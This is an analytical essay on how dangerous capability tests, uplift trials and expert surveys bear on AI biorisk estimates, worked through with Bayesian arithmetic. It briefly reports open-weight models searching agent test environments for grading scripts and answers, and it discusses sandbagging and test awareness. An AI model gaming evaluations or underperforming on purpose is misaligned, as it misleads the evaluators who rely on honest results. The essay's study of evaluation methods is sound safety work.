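# How Much Weight Dangerous Capability Evaluations Can Bear in AI Risk Estimates

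## Capability tests, risk estimates and the two sides of the dispute

A dangerous capability evaluation, or capability test, checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. The companies that build the largest models, and government institutes in the United States and Britain, test for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a model and what protections to add. It is harder to estimate from them how likely real attacks are and how bad they would be, and analysts disagree about how to do so. Some base their risk estimates mainly on test results. Others think the estimates should depend mostly on who wants to attack, what other obstacles they face and how much damage they could do.

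### What the tests do

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports that automated tests run quickly but often give only partial insight into a model, while tests that involve people take longer and give better evidence about the real world.

The cheapest kind of capability test is a question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about problems virologists run into in the lab. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop it and tried to write questions that a web search would not easily answer, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

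In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools and has to act over many steps. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 hacking exercises in which the model must find a weakness in a practice program and use it to recover a hidden string of text. Each exercise is listed with the fastest human team's time, which ranges from a few minutes to more than a day.

In an expert red-team exercise, knowledgeable people play the attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and of language models plan a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. The researchers scored the plans, and the teams with the model did not score significantly higher.

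That comparison group makes the RAND exercise nearly an uplift trial. Uplift is how much having the AI raises a person's chance of completing a task. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the AI at once, so an uplift trial gives some participants the AI and others only ordinary tools, then compares the groups. OpenAI ran an uplift trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

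All four kinds of result depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. If testers allow few attempts and supply poor tools, the model will perform worse than it might for a patient attacker.

### What a risk estimate contains

A risk estimate is a stated probability of a defined harm over a defined period, usually given with the size of the harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a group of at most five, working outside any terrorist organisation or state, will cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Without the AI capabilities that worry him, he puts the probability at 0.15% a year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and expected deaths at about 2,000 a year.

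A score on a virology quiz, whether 40% or 90%, does not specify an actor, a harm, a period, a probability or a severity. There is little dispute on this narrow point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", because they show what a model can do. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent, but people who design the tests make the same distinction. The definition of dangerous capability in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, excludes realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the model's output.

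Six factors lie between a score and a risk estimate.

- The number of people able to try. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. The answers ran from tens of thousands to under a hundred, largely because the two disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working at night.
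- The wish to try, meaning the share of able people who make an attempt in a given year. Profiles of attackers written for AI testing can omit it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) has six attributes (technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon), and all six are capacities.
- Technical success. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received full protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and still took five years to produce it, with help on site from the scientists who had designed it, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.
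- Escape from detection. A supplier may flag an order, or the police may find the laboratory first.
- Severity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026).
- Safeguards, such as a model's refusals and a developer's monitoring of accounts. Murray and colleagues handle these by splitting the attacker's chance of success in two: the chance of getting at the model's abilities in the first place, and the chance of succeeding once he has them.

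In the simplest arithmetic the factors multiply:

expected harm per year = N × w × s × e × D

Here N is the number of people able to try, w the share of them who try in a year, s the chance of technical success, e the chance of escaping detection and D the harm done by a successful attack. Safeguards mainly limit N and s, because they keep some attackers from getting the model's help. A bottleneck is a step that limits the chance of success whatever happens at the other steps. If s is close to zero because nobody outside a few institutes can carry out one laboratory step, a tenfold rise in w barely raises the risk.

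A capability test bears directly on N and s. The other terms must come from other sources, and an error in any of them changes the estimate by the same proportion. Someone who uses the higher of Olvera's two counts for N, and keeps the other terms the same, gets a figure hundreds of times larger than someone who uses the lower. The formula also treats the factors as independent, which they probably aren't. An easier method might tempt people who would never have attempted a hard one, in which case a rise in s would also raise w.

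### Bayes' rule in odds form

A test result is a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication: the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and a result E,

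P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give a novice real help in a laboratory. Models with that ability pass a certain test 80% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the new model passes, the odds that it has the ability rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

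That is a belief about the model, but a risk estimate concerns attacks. Suppose a model with the ability would double the yearly chance of some attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Before the test, the analyst would put the chance of the attack at 1.1 in 1,000 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2). After the model passed, the estimate would be 1.31 in 1,000. The pass would triple the analyst's confidence that the model has the ability but raise the risk estimate by only about a fifth. If the ability would instead multiply the chance of attack by a hundred, the same test result would nearly triple the risk estimate, from 10.9 to 31.5 in 1,000.

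The weight of a test result in a risk estimate depends heavily on a multiplier that the test does not measure. Much of the dispute is about the size of that multiplier.

### The two positions

The capability-anchored approach starts its risk estimate from what tests show a model can do. Its best argument draws on the rarity of biological attacks, which seems to favour the other side. Righetti notes that the most common explanation is technical difficulty, and that this difficulty is also part of why so few people try. If that is right, the historical record on intent partly reflects a shortage of skill, and it stops being a good guide once a model supplies that skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that rests on similar reasoning: the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage".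 In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI lends intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears that there are many such people and that sooner or later one of them would use an easy way to kill millions if one existed.

There is also a practical argument for relying on capability tests. Testers can examine every new model before release and repeat a test when someone doubts the result, but nobody can examine all the world's potential mass murderers. Checking a forecast against the past also helps little when the event almost never happens.

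Righetti's six-factor model includes motive and the chance of arrest, so using capability tests to estimate risk doesn't require inferring it directly from a test score. His approach is still capability-anchored, since his estimate changes between scenarios mainly in response to a hypothetical test result. The other inputs come from judgement and historical cases.

The actor-centred approach estimates risk by starting from who might attack, what they want and what they have done before. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience, argues that people who want to do harm choose the tool most likely to serve their purpose. For almost any purpose, she argues, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack works better than a virus, which nobody can aim or time. She grants that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but says it also makes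 bombs and cyberattacks easier, so attackers' order of preference stays roughly the same. This argument is strong because it can hold even if a model scores highly on a capability test. But it depends on AI helping about equally with the alternatives, which is an empirical question, and it fits attackers with practical aims better than someone who wants as many deaths as possible. Olvera herself allows that new kinds of attacker could emerge.

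Some historical cases support the argument, because attackers with skill or money did not cause mass death with unconventional weapons. Bergen compares Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher whose anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons in 2016. The Islamic State once taxed a population larger than New York City's but produced only weak mustard gas.

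Bergen nevertheless ends up worried that AI may break the pattern. His reason, that the alarm comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians, is weaker than the history that precedes it. He cites their warning that some systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. That is a capability result, so his departure from the actor-centred record relies on the kind of evidence whose weight is in question.

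Other critics of the capability-anchored approach focus less on motive than on the many steps needed to make and use a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that current assessments isolate a single variable or an early stage of a weapon's development, and so overrate access to information and underrate the work of fitting the stages together. Peppin and colleagues likewise asked for analysis of the whole chain from idea to release. Their conclusion that language models posed no immediate risk dates from December 2024 and concerned models that have long since been replaced, but their request for whole-chain analysis applies to newer models too. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, respond that assessments which treat unwritten laboratory skill as a barrier may create false security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out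 complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is a counterexample to the idea that amateurs cannot learn laboratory work, though making explosives is quite different from working with viruses.

### Three questions that run together

People in this dispute often confuse three questions: whether capability matters, whether the tests measure it, and whether anyone should base a risk estimate on it.

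Olvera and Amodei disagree on the empirical question of whether capability matters, that is, whether a model that really could coach a novice through the laboratory work would make attacks more likely. Amodei says it would, while Olvera comes close to saying that, for now, it would not.

After Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether the tests measure capability. That question is separate from how large the risk is. Brent and McKelvey, for example, think the benchmarks are inadequate and that the danger is larger for that reason. Evidence that a multiple-choice quiz is nothing like bench work counts against the quiz, but it doesn't settle how a good laboratory coach would affect the risk. Likewise, terrorists' preference for rifles does not make a virology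 test inaccurate.

Whether to build a risk figure on test results is a question of method, and people can accept both of the other points and still answer no. Many developers act on a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. This doesn't require a probability of attack. Those who do want a figure need a risk tolerance to compare it with, which is the greatest probability and size of harm that a developer or regulator says it will accept. Because the probability of an attack can't be measured directly, they may instead use a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that stands in for the level of risk. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives model evaluations as the example. A key control indicator is a similar signal of how well the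 safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues report that guidance on how to determine risk from such signals is still limited, even for tests that developers have applied correctly.

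## What a high score shows

A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous only if a harmless model would be much less likely to get one. This comparison is the likelihood ratio, and it is easy to consider only the dangerous model's half. A model that could coach someone through virology would do well on a virology test, but a model that couldn't might do well too.

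*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, is an example of the one-sided reading. Several models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols (OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% to their 38.4%), and the report treats this as a possible "concerning threshold crossing" that could lower the barriers for attackers. That may be right, but on other protocol-troubleshooting questions in the same report, o4-mini scored 14 points below the experts. Neither result shows how often a model that is no use to an attacker would score 45% on the first test.

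To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would substantially help a novice towards a biological weapon. Suppose also that dangerous models score high on a certain test 95% of the time. If harmless models score high 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, and a high score raises the analyst's estimate from 10% to 15%. If harmless models score high only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the estimate rises to 51%.

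Running more tests of the easy kind may not help much. Five high scores with a ratio of 1.6 each would raise belief from 10% to about 52% if the tests were independent. But if the same harmless models do well on all five, the first score raises belief to 15% and the other four add nothing.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Cai's December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, each question describes a laboratory problem and supplies the information needed to troubleshoot it, and the test-taker has to work out which factors matter. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets the point only by choosing every true statement and no false one.

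Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they hadn't seen before. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues, though a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague.

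Models outscored the expert virologists some time ago. Cai reports that GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, matched the median virologist in their own specialty. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the level of teams of top virologists. According to Hindustan Times, such results influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards, including Anthropic's decision in 2025.

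The newest scores come from a revised version with 279 questions. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), tested 13 such models on the 107 questions that don't need images. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 56.4% for the best of them, GLM-5.2, and 52% for Reflection's own model, Beam. Experts got 21.1% on the same questions.

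Nobody has measured how often harmless models score high, and doing so would be hard because it requires establishing by other means which models are harmless. The limited evidence suggests that they often do, if a high score means beating the average virologist. GPT-4o scored at about that level. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model also scored roughly on par with the experts, though no better than other open models. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference of 31%, with scores from 48.3% to 61%.

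When every model passes a test, the scores can't show whether the bar is too low and nearly all the models are harmless, or whether nearly all of them are dangerous. Reflection's rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited" doesn't settle the question, because the company defines the word partly by comparison with similar open-weight models. A model as dangerous as its rivals could get the same rating.

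Longer tasks give some evidence that a model can do well on quizzes and still be a poor assistant. Beam came first of 13 on the human-pathogen quiz and tied for third on the virology test, but it came eleventh on both agent tasks that Reflection ran, which involve computer work with DNA sequences. Those tasks used only ten sequences each, so the ranking is rough. Anthropic found that PhD-level experts using its models wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, and wrote them faster, than experts with only the internet. But every one of the protocols contained errors that would have made the experiment fail, Hindustan Times reports. So a model can score higher than experts and still give advice that fails in the laboratory. Such a model could still be harmful, since a persistent user might find the errors.

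### How format, leaks and saturation distort scores

The all-or-nothing scoring lowers everyone's score but also widens the gaps between test-takers. Suppose, for illustration, that every question has six statements and that a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who is right about 78% of statements would get about 22% of the questions right, while someone who is right about 90.5% would get 55%. A score two and a half times the experts' can therefore come from an advantage of only about 12 percentage points on individual statements.

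The format also puts the right answers on the page. A researcher whose cells are dying has to think of the possible causes, while a test-taker only has to recognise them. This can't fully explain the models' lead, because they also lead on free-response questions. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 research problems with written answers, Beam scored 37.9% against a reference of 14% for PhD-level biologists. However, a jury of three other models graded the answers, which is another possible source of error.

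Leaked answers are a bigger problem. If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have seen them in training or may find them by searching, and can then score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In the invented example, only 10% of harmless models pass the test. If leaks let a fifth of the models that would have failed pass as well, that share rises to 28%. The pass rate for dangerous models barely changes, because 95% of them passed already. A high score then raises the analyst's belief to 28% instead of 51%.

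People can exploit leaks too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. One of these was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. It was also the only test on which novices with models clearly beat the best model working alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. The researchers attribute this to the value of people and models working together, but the leak could also explain it. The Virology Capabilities Test is less exposed because its answers aren't public.

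Models that can act in a test environment can also cheat by looking for the answers there. During the agent tasks, Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched for files that might contain grading scripts or expected answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, neither found anything useful. A tester who doesn't read the records of what a model did couldn't tell whether it solved a task or copied the answer from a file.

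A test is saturated when so many models do well on it that it no longer separates them. Cai said of many biology tests that "they're pretty much saturated". No model comes close to 100% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but comparing models with human experts on it now adds little information. The first model to pass the experts was news, but a fourteenth should hardly change the mind of an analyst who already knew how recent models perform. Small differences between the leading models also mean little. The top five models on the human-pathogen test finished within one point of each other, and with 100 questions the margin of sampling error is several points.

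### Models alone and novices with models

Because an attacker is a person, uplift depends on how well people do with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, tested this on eight sets of biology tasks. They gave novices either several mid-2025 models or only internet search. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average of 22.2%. Novices without models scored 5.1%, which guessing could produce.

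Across all the tasks, the paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16 for accuracy between novices with models and novices without them. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high.

The study is smaller than its headline suggests. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the quizzes, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47 people, who had technical training, did the longer tasks. On one of those, a virology design problem, having the models gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where models help most, finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

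On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices who had several models to help them. On a molecular biology quiz, it scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. Comparing the novices' 27.7% on the virology test with the models' 55% to 61% exaggerates the gap, because those scores come from later models than the novices had. The novices' involvement evidently lowered the scores. About half of them expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

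Someone who thinks capability tests overstate danger can argue from this that a risk estimate should use the attacker's score, which is lower than the model's. Someone more worried can reply that the gap is an elicitation problem with an easy solution, because a novice who copied the model's answers would get the same score as the model. More people will do that as they get used to the tools.

The reply works for quizzes but much less well for laboratory work, where a novice can't just hand in the model's answer. The novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it, understand the advice and carry it out by hand. In the virology test, an expert has already written up the problem and chosen the relevant details. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work on the Soviet anthrax programme was mentioned earlier, adds in the *Hindustan Times* that a user who needs the model's help won't know when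 its advice is bad. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes the 2025 wet-lab trial, also warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps with physical experiments.

Still, the novice study is better evidence of uplift than a model's score alone, because it has a comparison group. It shows that people with no training in biology can get expert-level answers to some hard questions about laboratory work, and that safeguards did little to stop them. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' refusals. The study doesn't show whether those people could do anything with the answers, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question.

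### How far a score moved informed opinion

The most direct evidence of how much a high score should change a risk estimate comes from a survey of experts and forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

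In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar results. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

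A fivefold rise in a risk estimate is large for a quiz result. If a test result affects a risk estimate only by making it more probable that a model is dangerous, it can't multiply the estimate by more than it multiplies that probability. In the invented example, an easy test raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 15%, so it can raise the risk estimate by at most half, even if dangerous models make attacks a thousand times more likely. The more demanding test could raise the estimate about fivefold, but only if dangerous models make attacks vastly more likely. The experts must have thought the score was very informative, thought a dangerous model was very improbable beforehand, or taken something else into account as well.

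They probably did have something else in mind. An expert who expects a result after 2030, and is asked to imagine it in early 2026, has to imagine AI moving much faster than she thought it would. Part of the increase in her risk figure comes from that faster progress and its other effects.

Other answers in the survey also suggest caution. When the experts considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for the quiz. That difference may be noise, but one would expect a much higher estimate for the influenza scenario, which is far more alarming than a quiz score and close to the ability the quiz is supposed to indicate. Many respondents seem to have had a figure in mind for "AI has become worrying" and given it regardless of which sign of worry they were shown.

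A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, offers a partial check. They questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months after o3 had reached the score. If the earlier answers had predicted people's reactions well, the new panel's median starting estimate should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. These were mostly or entirely different people, they disagreed widely (the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%), and some may not have known about o3's result or may have counted on safeguards. Even so, the score arrived about five years early and had no visible effect on the median.

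The later panel also estimated the risk given stronger evidence. Its median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed a set of real laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A harmless model would seldom produce the 50% result, so that result should count for much more than a quiz score. Yet the later panel's estimate for it was only about as high as the earlier panel's estimate for the quiz score. The fivefold rise in the first survey is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how much the quiz score would raise informed people's risk estimates.

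### The case for harder tests

Harmless models can pass quizzes, so the obvious remedy is a test that they fail. The argument for building such tests starts from how people have reacted to results so far. When models answered biology questions well, sceptics replied that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then wrote questions that a web search couldn't answer, models did well on those, and sceptics replied that knowing facts is different from fixing a failed experiment. Now models do well at troubleshooting, and sceptics reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Each reply is reasonable, but together they mean that people are reassured when a model fails and never quite alarmed when it passes. A developer could therefore build a truly dangerous model, watch it pass every test and still lack a result strong enough to justify an expensive response.

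Advocates of harder tests prefer to first agree on a result that would change minds, then design a test that could produce it. Their preferred example is a large randomised trial in which people without laboratory training try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would show clear uplift in such a trial 60% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time. A positive result would raise the analyst's belief that the model is dangerous from 10% to 77%, compared with 15% for the easy test from the start of this section. A negative result is less reassuring on the harder test, because a dangerous model would fail it 40% of the time. It would lower her belief to about 4%, while a negative result on the easy test would lower it to about 1%. This is a reason to keep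 easy tests even if passing them is weak evidence of danger.

Hard tests take more resources, and their results come later. The 2025 wet-lab trial involved 153 people for eight weeks, and four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the results, Hindustan Times reports. Making components of a real weapon to demonstrate uplift would also probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. And people could still dispute the result. It isn't obvious whether a 5% success rate among novices should alarm anyone, and if the groups with and without AI both did well, the trial would show that the work is easier than people thought, but not that AI made it easier.

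Developers could address the delay by holding back a model until its trial is over, as Hindustan Times suggests for any model with a marked jump in biological ability. That gets expensive if every release needs a trial. It would cost less to run trials on a few models with different quiz scores and use the results to calibrate the quizzes. Researchers would begin to learn which scores go with real uplift and how often a high score is a false alarm, so trials of old models would help them interpret a new model's quiz score. Estimating the false-alarm rate would take more than one or two trials, though, and the models would have to differ enough in their actual usefulness for the comparison to be informative.

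## What a low score or a null trial can rule out

A low score on an easy test can be good evidence that a model is harmless, even if so many harmless models pass the test that a high score is poor evidence of danger. In the invented example, the analyst starts with a 10% belief that a new model is dangerous. A harmless model scores low on the easy test 40% of the time, but a dangerous model does so only 5% of the time, because the questions are well within its ability. A low score is eight times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so it lowers her belief from 10% to 1.4%. A high score on the same test raised it only to 15%.

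All of this depends on a dangerous model scoring low only 5% of the time. Suppose the testers write poor prompts, allow one attempt and give the model no tools, so that a dangerous model would score low 30% of the time. A low score then lowers her belief only to 7.7%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of these tests produced it, or how strong the evidence is.

Luca Righetti, in a post for the research organisation METR (2026), writes that benchmarks on which models did worse than experts helped companies rule out risks. Leading models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so their developers rarely get such low scores. They have to rely on harder tests and on trials with people, where a failure is weaker evidence of safety and depends on more assumptions.

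### The premises of a rule-out

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who cite a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety should publish the assumptions they rely on, so that outside experts can check them. Four assumptions matter most for attacks by people.

Testers have to get at least as much help from the model as an attacker would. They also have to think of the same routes to harm, since a test can't cover a route that nobody thought of. Testers can achieve this against amateurs because they can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if the developer publishes them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and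 cannot do* (2024) points out that a state with its own specialists might also do better than the testers. It adds that such an attacker may see little point in getting help from a model that is no better than its own staff.

A low score can rule out a capability only if the model showed its full ability on the test. In an old cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who took 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its single-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

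Low scores from current models can leave similar doubts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the grading criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed. Each agent tried each of the 20 tasks only once, and the laboratory's decision may not always have been the only good one. The 40% score may understate the help an attacker who knows the field would get, because that person could supply the hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

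A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would have to recognise the test and have a reason to want a low score. Since 2025, developers have reported that their models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. The two open-weight models that searched for grading scripts during Reflection's agent tasks also seem to have expected to be scored, but they were looking for a way to score higher. A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it. Testers can reduce this risk by training the model on the task, which should bring out a hidden ability if people can supply good examples. Barnett and Thiergart note that this won't work for abilities people lack.

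A model's failure on a task helps rule out a harm only if an attacker would need the model to do that task. If the attacker could use a different method, or hire someone for the step the model can't do, the failure proves little. In an early 2025 call for new tests, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that are bottlenecks or necessary difficult steps on the way to a catastrophe. Failure on such a task is more reassuring because an attacker can't easily get around it.

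To rule out a dangerous capability, a result must still hold when people use the model with later tools. Users find better prompts over time, and other companies build software around the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again and tighten the safeguards, so the result has to hold only until the next test. For this reason, METR's post allows some extra risk between tests, provided misuse is unlikely in the meantime. Nobody can recall published weights, so the result for an open-weight model has to hold for whatever tools people build later.

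### Lower bounds and probabilities

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can set only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. No known method shows that testers got the model's best performance. In Barnett and Thiergart's view, more thorough testing doesn't solve this, because the next prompt or tool might succeed where all the earlier ones failed.

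Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a risk estimate doesn't need proof. The failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous as long as dangerous models fail the test less often than harmless ones do. Better elicitation makes that difference larger. Open Philanthropy aims for reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets", which is a more modest goal than a true upper bound. For misuse that is often enough, since attackers' budgets are also limited. If a skilled team spends months trying to get dangerous help from a model and fails, a lone novice will probably fail as well.

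Barnett and Thiergart grant part of this, writing that for misuse, testers need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out. Their argument is strongest for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had found.

Several failed trials can lower a probability a lot, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In the invented example, a dangerous model fails the hard trial 40% of the time. One failure lowered the analyst's belief from 10% to about 4%, and three would lower it to about 0.8% if the trials were independent. Suppose instead that half of a dangerous model's failures come from a problem that affects all three trials, such as poor prompts or a model that hides its ability. Three failures then lower her belief only to about 2.4%, and more trials with the same problem would never take it below 2%. She would learn more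 if a different team ran a trial with different tools.

### RAND's 2024 study

A null result in a trial with people means the researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had the AI and those who didn't. This can happen because the AI doesn't help, or because the trial was too small to detect the help it gave.

RAND's red-team study of attack plans, published in January 2024, had a null result of this kind. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. The participants worked in teams, which left few plans to compare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests. The study therefore measured the models' abilities and safeguards together, and an attacker who got past the refusals might have done better. The result was useful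 evidence about the models of 2023, but it is very weak evidence about those of 2026.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND study.

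Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and their only instructions were the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Earlier hands-on studies had included ten people or fewer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial whose main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible both with models making novices much less likely to finish and with models more than doubling their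 chances.

Only nine participants finished, so a few people could have changed the result. If three more participants with models had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79.

The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to finish without models and 40.4% with them. With a difference of that size, the trial would have had a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant effect (its statistical power). Far fewer people finished, so the actual power was much lower. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

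Without models, 6.6% of participants succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. If models had raised the rate to 12%, the chance of a non-significant result would still have been nearly two in three. An analyst who had thought a doubling of the odds and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the result wasn't significant, should lower her belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%. If her alternative to no effect was a tripling, she should lower her belief in it to about 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect, because the group with models did slightly worse.

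### Signs of a smaller effect

The trial also measured partial success, and people with models did better on most of these measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

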